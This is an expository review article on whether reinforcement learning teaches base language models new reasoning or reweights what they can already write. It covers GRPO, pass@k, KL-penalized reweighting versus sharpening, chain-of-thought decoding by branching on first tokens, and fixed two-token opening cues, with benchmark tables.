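# Matching Reinforcement-Learned Reasoning with Untrained Base Models

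## Base models, reinforcement learning and the question of what training adds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights (its billions of numerical parameters) on a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. For mathematics and programming, the most important later stage is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and updates to the weights make the successful attempts more likely.

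The gains from RL can be large. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. Its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest for school students.

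Researchers disagree about what the gain from RL consists of. RL may teach the model to reason in ways it could not before, or it may only make the model more likely to produce successful solutions that the base model could already write. One way to investigate is to see how much of the gain other methods can recover from the base model without changing its weights.

### From next-token probabilities to text

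Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever has followed it so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

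Here x is a complete answer of T tokens, including all the working before the final result, and every factor also depends on the prompt. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. An answer of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the model will almost never write that exact solution twice. A 10% chance of solving a problem is therefore the combined probability of an enormous number of different texts that all end in the right result.

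The probability that a model writes a given answer is a product of token probabilities, which can be split at any point. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) splits it just after the start, into the probability of the opening and the probability of the continuation given that opening. A model may do very well after an opening that it seldom writes.

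Turning the probabilities into text is called decoding. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, which can be adjusted with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The decoder raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at τ = 0.5 the decoder squares and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding.

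Temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that this differs from raising the probability of each whole answer to a power, which gives the *power distribution* that their method targets.

Decoding settings affect the measured gap between two models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues got 16.67% from Qwen3-4B-Base with greedy decoding and 10.00% with sampling at temperature 0.6. The greedy figure comes from a single run with five correct answers, so much of the difference could be luck, but the gap to a stronger model is 6.67 points wider when measured from the lower score.

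### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

The usual way to train a model to reason is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which an automatic checker gives a reward r of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program against its tests. The intermediate steps receive no separate reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average reward.

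The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model generates a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above average and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on how much a single update can change these probabilities.

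If a group has eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Because these scores depend on comparison with the rest of the group, practitioners often run GRPO with many answers per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per problem. Its rewards came from a second trained model that scored the answers, whereas RLVR uses the automatic checker instead.

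If all the answers in a group fail, their rewards all equal the group average, and the group gives the update no direction. A correct solution that the model writes once in a thousand attempts will appear in only about 6% of groups of 64. GRPO can therefore reinforce only what the model already produces often enough to appear in its samples. This does not settle what training adds, because all problems share the same weights. Progress on an easy problem can raise the chance of solving a hard one, so an answer that was too rare to reinforce at the start may become common enough later in training.

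### Measuring accuracy and the recovered gap

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over a benchmark's problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from each model on 120 AIME problems, or 1,920 answers per model. Of these, 192 of the base model's answers were correct (10.00%), compared with 371 of the RL-trained model's (19.32%).

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The base model's pass@16 in the same experiment was 30.00%, so 36 of the 120 problems had at least one correct answer among their 16 samples. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that OpenAI's early code model Codex solved with probabilities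 of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Ten attempts at the 0.17 problem give an 84% chance of at least one success, while a hundred attempts at the 0.005 problem give only 39%.

In practice nobody knows p, and Chen and colleagues showed that putting an estimate of it into this formula biases the result. Their alternative starts from n sampled answers of which c are correct, and computes the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one correct one:

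pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 comes to 1 − 1001/1820 = 45%, against 41% from the naive formula.

Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts does. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and best on pass@100 at temperature 0.8, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a success. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when k is large, so the two measures can also rank these models differently.

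The *recovered gap* is the share of the difference in pass@1 that an intervention on the base model closes:

recovered gap = (intervention − base) / (RL-trained − base)

One of Zhang and colleagues' procedures borrows a few of the RL-trained model's tokens and reached 18.44%, or 354 correct answers. Its recovery rate is (354 − 192) / (371 − 192) = 162/179, or 90.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 77.0% to 108.6%, because a few problems can shift both the numerator and the denominator. Recovery can exceed 100%, and the same procedure reached 106.6% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effects of different interventions may overlap, so their recovery rates are not additive. The measure also depends on the RL model, since a weakly trained one leaves a small gap that is easier to close.

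### Reweighting and sharpening

There is an exact sense in which RL can be said to reweight what a base model already does. Many RL recipes include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model π, of the logarithm of π(x)/p(x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Training then maximises

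J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where β sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible π has a simple form:

π*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version that keeps β throughout. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

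With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, β = 0.5 raises that to about 45% and β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. The relative odds of any two correct answers stay the same as in the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the distribution obtained by sampling repeatedly from the base model and discarding every wrong answer.

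This describes real training only with three qualifications. First, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) point out in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that many successful runs drop the penalty. With β = 0, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that repeats a single solution, so the formula no longer specifies a target. Second, a language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so on paper almost any change can count as reweighting what the model "already does". The claim is informative only if the base model produces the answers in question within a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues similarly note that with astronomically many samples even random tokens would produce a solution. Third, the formula describes problems for which a reward exists. The trained model has no checker to consult on a benchmark problem, so its weights must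 already contain whatever separates good answers from bad ones.

*Sharpening* is narrower. It also changes the relative probabilities of answers, but the weight depends only on p(x), so that likely answers become likelier whether or not they are right. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show how it fits the same formula: replace the checker's reward with β(α − 1)·log p(x), the base model's own log-probability times a constant, and the optimum becomes proportional to p(x)^α. Here is an invented problem with three possible answers, of which only B is correct:

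| Answer | Base model | Sharpened (α = 2) | Reweighted by reward (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 66% | 17% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 24% | 76% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 11% | 7% |

Sharpening makes the model worse here because its most likely answer is wrong. When the most likely answer is right, sharpening improves the model without a checker.

RL can resemble sharpening even though its reward depends on correctness, because likely answers appear in more groups and so get more updates. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports this bias in a deliberately simple setting, a two-layer network trained with GRPO for 200 steps. Answers that were already probable gained the most, and on the harder versions of the task pass@32 fell during training. This is weak evidence about large models, though the mechanism does not depend on network size.

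### Two hypotheses, and what a match can show

One hypothesis is that RL mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The trained model would then solve more problems on the first attempt because it favours solutions that the base model wrote only occasionally. The other hypothesis is that RL teaches new abilities. Yue and colleagues trace the appeal of this idea to games such as Go, where RL agents discovered strategies that no one had shown them.

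The literature often frames the choice as "new skills or sharpening", which omits reweighting, the case in the last column of the table above, where the reward picks out answers that the base model could write but did not favour. Mittal and colleagues found that training on a correctness reward beat training that only sharpened, most clearly on difficult problems. That counts against sharpening as the whole explanation but is consistent with reweighting. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, propose an explanation in between, that RL teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result or backtracking, that the base model can already carry out.

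Experiments that leave a base model's weights unchanged help show what training adds. If the base model matches the RL-trained model's accuracy, everything its solutions required was either already in the weights or supplied by the intervention. The smaller the intervention, the more must have been in the weights. A failure to match is much less informative, because an untried intervention might succeed.

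"Untrained" therefore means something different in each experiment, depending on what the intervention brings with it:

| Experiment | Treatment of the base model | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, accepting or rejecting each rewrite by the base model's own probabilities | Much more computation per answer; no training data and no checker |
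| Wang and colleagues | Starts every answer with the same two tokens | A choice of tokens made on 30 training problems, without their solutions |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Adds steering vectors to the model's internal activations | Vectors fitted to a reasoning model's output, and that model's signals on when to apply them |
| Zhang and colleagues | Swaps in the RL-trained model's token at about 4% of positions | The tokens themselves, from an RL-trained model that runs at every step |

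The word "base" also needs care. All three models in Mittal and colleagues' experiments were already instruction-tuned, and Yue and colleagues also started from fine-tuned models in their code experiments. Even a model with no such tuning may have seen worked reasoning before RL. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on curated data. Wang and colleagues found that this data included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with the word "Okay". For such a model, a match with RL may reflect what its developers added late in pretraining as much as what it learned from ordinary text.

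## Chain-of-thought decoding: branching on the first token

A language model solves more problems when it writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. The usual way to get one from a base model was to put worked examples or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Such a prompt may also teach the model how to approach the problem, so a good result does not show what the model could do without it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left out the examples and the instruction and changed only the decoding. Given only the question, their base models mostly answered at once and often wrongly, but some of the less likely first tokens led to a correct worked solution.

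### The procedure

The method, *chain-of-thought decoding*, has four steps:

1. Take the k most probable first tokens of the answer. The default is k = 10.
2. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding. This gives k complete answers, or branches, and the branch that starts with the most probable token is the ordinary greedy answer.
3. Find the tokens in each branch that state the final result.
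4. Score each branch by the model's margin of preference for those tokens, and return the result from the branch with the highest score.

The score is the *answer-confidence margin*:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)]

The sum runs over the n tokens of the final result, and each probability depends on the text before it. Suppose a branch ends in 64, which the model writes as two tokens, "6" and "4". If the top two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03 for the first digit and 0.90 and 0.06 for the second, the margins are 0.92 and 0.84, and Δ is their average, 0.88. The score does not include the probabilities of the tokens in the working. Wang and Zhou also tried using only the top token's probability, which did slightly worse. They rejected entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are over the whole vocabulary, as inaccurate for large vocabularies.

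Branching selects first tokens by rank, so the tenth most likely token gets a full branch even if its probability is so small that ordinary sampling would rarely draw it. Branching later in the answer usually helps less, because a model that has started with a wrong number rarely recovers.

Wang and Zhou also tested a version that adds up the margins of all branches that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. This makes the choice less sensitive to small differences between branches.

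### A worked problem

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. Wang and Zhou print five of the ten branches from PaLM-2 Large, a base model from Google:

| Rank of first token | Content of the branch | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
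| 1 (greedy) | The figure alone | $60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The figure alone | $60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | One sentence giving the total | $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence giving the total | $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Full price of $80, less a $16 discount on eight glasses | $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote over these branches would return $60. The four wrong branches have a combined margin of 0.177, so the method picks the correct answer whether it takes the branch with the largest margin or adds up the margins for each answer.

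The margin sometimes separates correct and incorrect answers less clearly. In another problem, a farmer has 16 eggs, uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. Four of the ten branches reach the correct $18, with a combined margin of 3.49. Another branch writes the correct expression, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, but evaluates it as 20, and its margin of 0.561 is almost the same as the 0.584 of one correct branch. In a third problem, a branch from the open model Mistral-7B only repeats the question, yet its margin is 0.722, compared with 0.227 for the greedy answer. Wang and Zhou therefore filter out answers that end in a question mark, along with empty answers and those that reach the length limit.

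Part of the effect may come from copying. In the glasses problem, the working reaches 64 and the closing sentence repeats it. Copying a number already in the text is easy for a language model, so a high margin may partly reflect that the model wrote out some working first, whether or not it was correct.

### Results

Wang and Zhou ran the method on four sizes of PaLM-2, on Mistral-7B and on Gemma-7B. On GSM8K, PaLM-2 Large went from 34.8% with greedy decoding to 63.2%. The Mistral results cover both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, which had further training on examples of how to respond to requests:

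| Benchmark | Base, greedy | Base, branching | Instruction-tuned, greedy | Instruction-tuned, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 14.3% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 73.5% |

In the year-parity task, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. A direct answer is close to a guess, but when a branch states the year first, the model can work out the parity from it. Mistral-7B does not know every birth year, so Wang and Zhou marked its answers against the year it gave when asked separately.

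Random sampling did not produce the same gain. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 7.5% when sampled at temperature 0.7, which is worse than greedy decoding. A majority vote over ten samples, a method called *self-consistency*, reached 12.9%, about half the accuracy of decoding with ten branches. Without a prompt for reasoning, the model's first tokens vary too little for sampling to find the worked solutions.

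The score used to pick a branch mattered as much as the branching. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, greedy decoding with PaLM-2 Large got 44% right. Picking the branch with the highest total probability, which is related to the quantity power sampling uses, lowered this to 37%. Picking by log-probability divided by branch length gave 51%, and picking by answer margin gave 72%.

Wang and Zhou also checked the highest-margin branches for the first 100 questions by hand and found step-by-step working in 88% of them. If this figure and the 72% accuracy come from the same run, at least 16 of these branches contained working but ended in a wrong answer. They do not report how often the other branches contained working, so the 88% alone does not show how well the margin separates branches with working from those without, and the comparison of scores is better evidence.

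Accuracy generally rose with k, which suggests that correct worked solutions often begin with low-ranked first tokens. The choice of k mattered less for instruction-tuned models, because their training had already moved most worked solutions into the first few branches.

### The comparison with instruction tuning

The 2024 experiment did not include a model trained by RL on checked answers. It used instruction-tuned models for comparison, and the instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K. If that score is used in place of an RL-trained model's, the share of the gap recovered is (63.2 − 34.8) / (67.8 − 34.8), or 86%. For Mistral-7B, the share is 71%.

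In these figures, the base model gets ten attempts and the instruction-tuned model gets one. When both Mistral models use ten branches, the share of the gap recovered on GSM8K falls to 54%. A simple instruction can also do better than branching. PaLM-2 Large reached 75.1% with a step-by-step instruction and a single greedy answer, against 64.1% with ten branches, summed margins and no instruction. Mistral-7B did better with branching, scoring 25.3% against 17.5% with the instruction. Combining the instruction with ten branches and summed margins raised accuracy to 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral-7B.

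The worked solutions were also short. Wang and Zhou capped PaLM-2's answers at 128 tokens and the Mistral base model's at 200 on mathematics, whereas Wang and colleagues, who compare base models with RL-trained ones, allow 31,744. The experiment shows that base models could write a few sentences of correct working after an unlikely first token. It did not cover the long solutions, with checking and backtracking, that RL-trained models write for contest problems.

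One advantage of PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B is that they came out in 2023, before there were RL-trained reasoning models whose output could end up in their training data. They must have learned to write worked solutions from other text, which is harder to establish for recent base models.

### Where it was weak

Wang and Zhou used synthetic tasks with adjustable difficulty to find where the hidden solutions run out. Coin Flip asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of possible flips. Web of Lies asks whether the last person in a chain of statements is telling the truth. These are the results for PaLM-2 Large, from greedy decoding to branching:

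| Task | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip (2 or 4 rounds) | 70% → 94% | 48% → 55% |
| Web of Lies (3 or 5 statements) | 76% → 87% | 53.6% → 57.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 39% → 56% | 0% → 16% |

Coin Flip and Web of Lies have two possible answers, and accuracy on their hardest versions stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Most difficulty levels had only 100 examples, so gains of four to seven points could be noise. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 39.2% on object counting and fell from 58.8% to 58.0% on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible.

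The branches for these tasks contained reasoning steps, but the steps had errors. On Coin Flip and Web of Lies, the model lost track of the current state, and in arithmetic it calculated from left to right instead of following the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found correct chains when a solution needed one or two steps, but the model began to struggle at three or more. They concluded that worked examples in the prompt teach the model a procedure for such tasks, whereas on ordinary word problems the examples mostly bring out one it already has.

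This is a limit on selection of any kind. If none of the ten branches is correct, no score can find a correct one.

### Later tests

*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on three base models. On GSM8K, the method raised accuracy from 10.5% to 21.9% for Mistral-7B, from 11.6% to 25.4% for Gemma-7B, and from 17.9% to 36.3% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral's accuracy roughly doubled, though the gain was smaller than in 2024. On the sports task, only Gemma improved by more than one percentage point.

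They also collected 100 GSM8K questions on which the greedy branch was wrong and checked the other branches. The branch from the second most likely token was correct on 8 questions, and the branch from the tenth was correct on 44. The correct branches they list had average margins between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on rank, and the wrong ones between 0.09 and 0.20. These results support using a large k and treating the margin as a signal.

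However, the margin depends heavily on which tokens count as the answer. Luo and colleagues compared taking the last number in the branch with appending "So the answer is:" and scoring whatever the model writes next. With the appended phrase, accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith often fell back towards that of greedy decoding, probably because a model can restate a wrong answer already in the text as easily as a right one. Wang and Zhou had used the same phrase with PaLM-2, but only to locate the matching tokens in the original branch, and they scored those tokens instead.

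The 2026 method does not need a clearly marked answer, so it can handle questions with free-form replies. It scores the restated answer by its margin, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the working, and adds up the scores of answers with similar meanings. It also spreads its ten branches over ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and branches again where the probability of a chosen token dips sharply. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that contained the correct answer rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. On GSM8K, which has the kind of problems where the original method works best, the new method was more accurate than the original for Llama but less accurate for Mistral and Gemma.

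Models that have already learned to reason gain less. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) used ten branches on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an RL-trained reasoning model. Its accuracy rose from 53.67% to 58.52% on GSM8K but fell from 79.44% to 77.77% on MultiArith. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MultiArith. The Qwen figures need some caution because the much smaller Gemma scores over 30 points higher on GSM8K in the same table, which suggests that something in the set-up held the distilled model back.

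### What became of the margin

van Niekerk and colleagues turned the margin into a training signal. They generated ten branches per question, ranked them by margin and trained a reward model to reproduce the ranking. RL with this reward brought the Qwen model to 58.62% on GSM8K with a single greedy answer, which matches the ten-branch result at a tenth of the cost. No correct answers entered the training, so this is close to sharpening.

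It also shares the weakness of sharpening, and van Niekerk and colleagues warn that it may reinforce errors about which a model is confident. On one commonsense question in their experiments, a model gave a wrong option a probability of 0.993 and the right one 0.004. RL with the margin reward lowered the wrong option to 0.712, but the model still chose it. On a test of paired solutions to mathematics problems, their reward models matched human annotators' preferences in 76% and 81% of cases, compared with 97% for a reward model trained on human preferences.

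Summing margins over several branches has been more accurate than choosing the single highest-scoring branch. In Luo and colleagues' tests with Gemma-7B, choosing one branch cut GSM8K accuracy from 21.8% to 15.3%, while replacing the margin with entropy cut it to 18.3%. In Wang and Zhou's earlier tests, summing improved accuracy by less than a percentage point without a prompt but by more than eight points with one.

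Other papers apply the margin to new kinds of output. *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding* (2024) uses it on responses that contain several answers, and *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) averages it over a whole generated program. Diffusion language models, which can fill in text out of order, can use a margin to choose which position to fill next, but the raw margin works poorly there. In *When Confidence Misleads* (2026), margin-based decoding averaged 23.98% on four reasoning benchmarks with the model LLaDA, and corrections to the procedure raised this to 51.07%.

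In long reasoning, the final answer is only a small part of the text, so recent methods measure confidence throughout. *DeepLook* (2026) computes confidence from the top few token probabilities, averages it over fixed-length segments and starts new branches when a segment's average falls well below the recent level. This approach uses confidence to allocate computation as well as to choose which finished answer to keep.

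Branching on the first token also leaves later choices to the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that forcing one opening token recovers a substantial part of the RL gain, but that using the RL-trained model's later choices as well recovers more. Wang and colleagues chose a fixed opening by agreement between sampled answers, without using the margin or searching separately for each problem.

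## Fixing the first two tokens of the answer

Wang and colleagues started every answer with the same two tokens, instead of branching on each problem, and let the base model write the rest with ordinary sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second is "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the tokens are "Alright" and a comma. Neither *opening cue* contains an instruction or a worked example. The cue raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RL-trained counterpart. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 72% to 87%, the same as its RL-trained counterpart's.

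### Choosing the cue without reference answers

The search for a cue uses 30 problems from the MATH training set, without their solutions:

1. *Beam search* builds candidate openings one token at a time, keeping the 20 that the base model finds most probable on average over the 30 problems. It stops at two tokens.
2. The base model writes 16 continuations of each opening for each problem.
3. For each opening and problem, the searchers measure how much the 16 final answers disagree.
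4. They keep the opening with the least disagreement, averaged over the problems.

The entropy of the answers measures disagreement. It is H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that end in answer a. Responses with no final answer count as a separate category. If all 16 agree, H is 0. If 12 give one answer and 4 give another, H is 0.81.

For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue had an average entropy of 0.44, compared with 1.46 for the model's ordinary answers. To check this choice, Wang and colleagues scored 500 two-token openings on MATH-500 itself. The chosen cue came eighth with 77.3%, and the best reached 78.4%. All seven that beat it were variants of "Alright" or consisted of formatting tokens.

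Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, and sometimes a poor one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening with the lowest entropy was the token that ends the text, and none of the openings tried on that model helped. The search can also miss good openings that the base model would rarely write. For SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, the search chose "The" after a blank line and never proposed "Okay". On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, "The" raised the model's accuracy from 17.2% to 21.8%, while "Okay" raised it to 45.8%.

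The choice of tokens matters. Five openings made of two random tokens scored between 27% and 42% on MATH-500 with Olmo-3-7B, no better than having no cue. Longer and more explicit openings did not do better than two well-chosen tokens. For Qwen3-14B, an automatic prompt optimiser with access to correct answers and a second language model produced a 64-token opening about analysing the problem "carefully and methodically". It reached 79.3%, compared with 86.6% for "Alright" and a comma.

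### Results on seven benchmarks

Each base model kept its one cue for every benchmark, including the code problems. These are pass@1 scores in percent, from 32 answers per problem:

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | RL-trained | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
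| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

With the cue, the Olmo-3-7B base model matches its RL-trained version on MATH-500 and on code, but it falls further short as the mathematics gets harder. The cue closes 81% of the gap on AMC 23, which is easier than AIME, and 49% on AIME 2024. GSM8K is a poor benchmark for this comparison because the RL-trained Olmo does surprisingly badly on it.

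Qwen3-14B matches its RL-trained counterpart on all six mathematics benchmarks, but that counterpart was trained for only 300 steps on the MATH training problems. The Olmo counterpart is a model that the Allen Institute trained and released. The Qwen result may therefore be partly due to a weaker comparison model. Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B also suggest this. Wang and colleagues raised its MATH-500 score to 75.4% with RL, and their cue reached 71.5%, closing 81% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on other problems and got 84.4%, and forcing "Alright" on the base model closed 35% of the gap on AIME. The two groups used different prompts and length limits, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

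The cue mostly makes success more frequent on problems that the base model could already solve. Olmo-3-7B solves 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) without the cue, and 95.4% with it. On harder problems, the cue can also lead to solutions that 16 ordinary attempts usually miss. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%.

### Why two tokens make such a difference

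Part of the explanation is that the base model often does not settle down to solve the problem. The prompt for Olmo-3-7B ends by telling the model to put its answer on its own line after "Answer:", with no full stop. The model usually supplies the full stop and then starts either a new line or a new paragraph. Its accuracy depends heavily on which of the two it chooses:

| How the uncued answer begins | Share of answers | Accuracy |
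|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The overall score of about 42% is therefore an average of very different behaviours. After a blank line, the model nearly always writes "Okay" and works through the problem. After a single new line, it often writes "Answer" and a number straight away, and 14% of these answers are right. In one test problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school, and the model has to find the size of the school. It gave 1002 in five tokens when it started with "Answer", but wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct 1251 when it started with the cue.

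On the 340 problems where the model produced both kinds of opening, answers that began with a blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. Easier problems prompting a blank line more often could therefore explain only part of the difference in the table. Forcing the opening removes this possible bias. The blank line alone gives 76.6% accuracy, and "Okay" alone gives 74.9%, although "Okay" is on average only the 542nd most likely token directly after the prompt.

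The size of the gain therefore also depends on the prompt. Switching to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed result raised Qwen3-14B from 55.3% to 72.2% without a cue, about as much as the best cue added under the first prompt. RL-trained models are also sensitive to the prompt. An RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% under the prompt used in its training and 54.3% under the other one, where adding its cue raised its score to 92.4%. Much of what this model learned from RL was evidently how to start well after one particular prompt.

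### Length and position

Cued answers are longer, with Olmo-3-7B's average rising from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but several comparisons suggest that the extra computation is not the main reason they score better. Putting the random token "marginBottom" after the blank line raised the average to 11,540 tokens but cut accuracy to 33%. Starting with "To" after a blank line halved the median length and still raised accuracy from 41.5% to 56.7%. When Wang and colleagues cut the existing answers off at various lengths and regraded them, the cued answers were ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards and matched the RL-trained model at roughly half its token budget.

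Majority voting is another way to use more computation. Without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a vote over nine answers per problem to do as well as a single cued answer, which took 6.7 times as many tokens. Qwen3-14B needed 18 answers.

The cue must also come early. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's answers. The model scored 69–71% with "Okay" in the first or second paragraph, 23–30% with it in the third to sixth, and 38% without it.

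To investigate why, they looked at the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a network computes internally at each token. They stored 48,496 of these from training documents of known type, then found the ten stored states most similar to each state in a new answer. Wherever they inserted "Okay", these matches shifted towards reasoning traces (the written-out working of reasoning models). The shift lasted through the next 128 tokens when the insertion came early and faded quickly when it came late. Similarity alone does not produce correct answers, though. The opening "Problem" moved the states towards documents about how to reason, but the model scored only 6.3% because it restated the task, listed the steps and often never did the calculation.

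### What RL does to the opening

RL makes the cues more likely. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of the blank line followed by "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of "Alright" followed by a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the base and RL-trained models at each position, given the same preceding text. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was greatest at the first two tokens and small from then on. Small differences can still matter over thousands of tokens, so later choices may also contribute.

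A more direct test of the opening split each answer between two versions of Olmo-3-7B. One version wrote everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens, and the other finished the answer. When the RL-trained model wrote the opening and the base model continued, accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 75.1% for the RL-trained model alone. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 43.7%. This second figure is harder to interpret, because an uncued answer with no early blank line may be almost finished before the RL-trained model takes over.

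Wang and colleagues then ran GRPO twice on each of four base models, once normally and once with the cue already in place at the start of every training answer. Each run had 300 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 32 problems. They excluded the cue from the training objective so that the updates could change only how the model continued from it.

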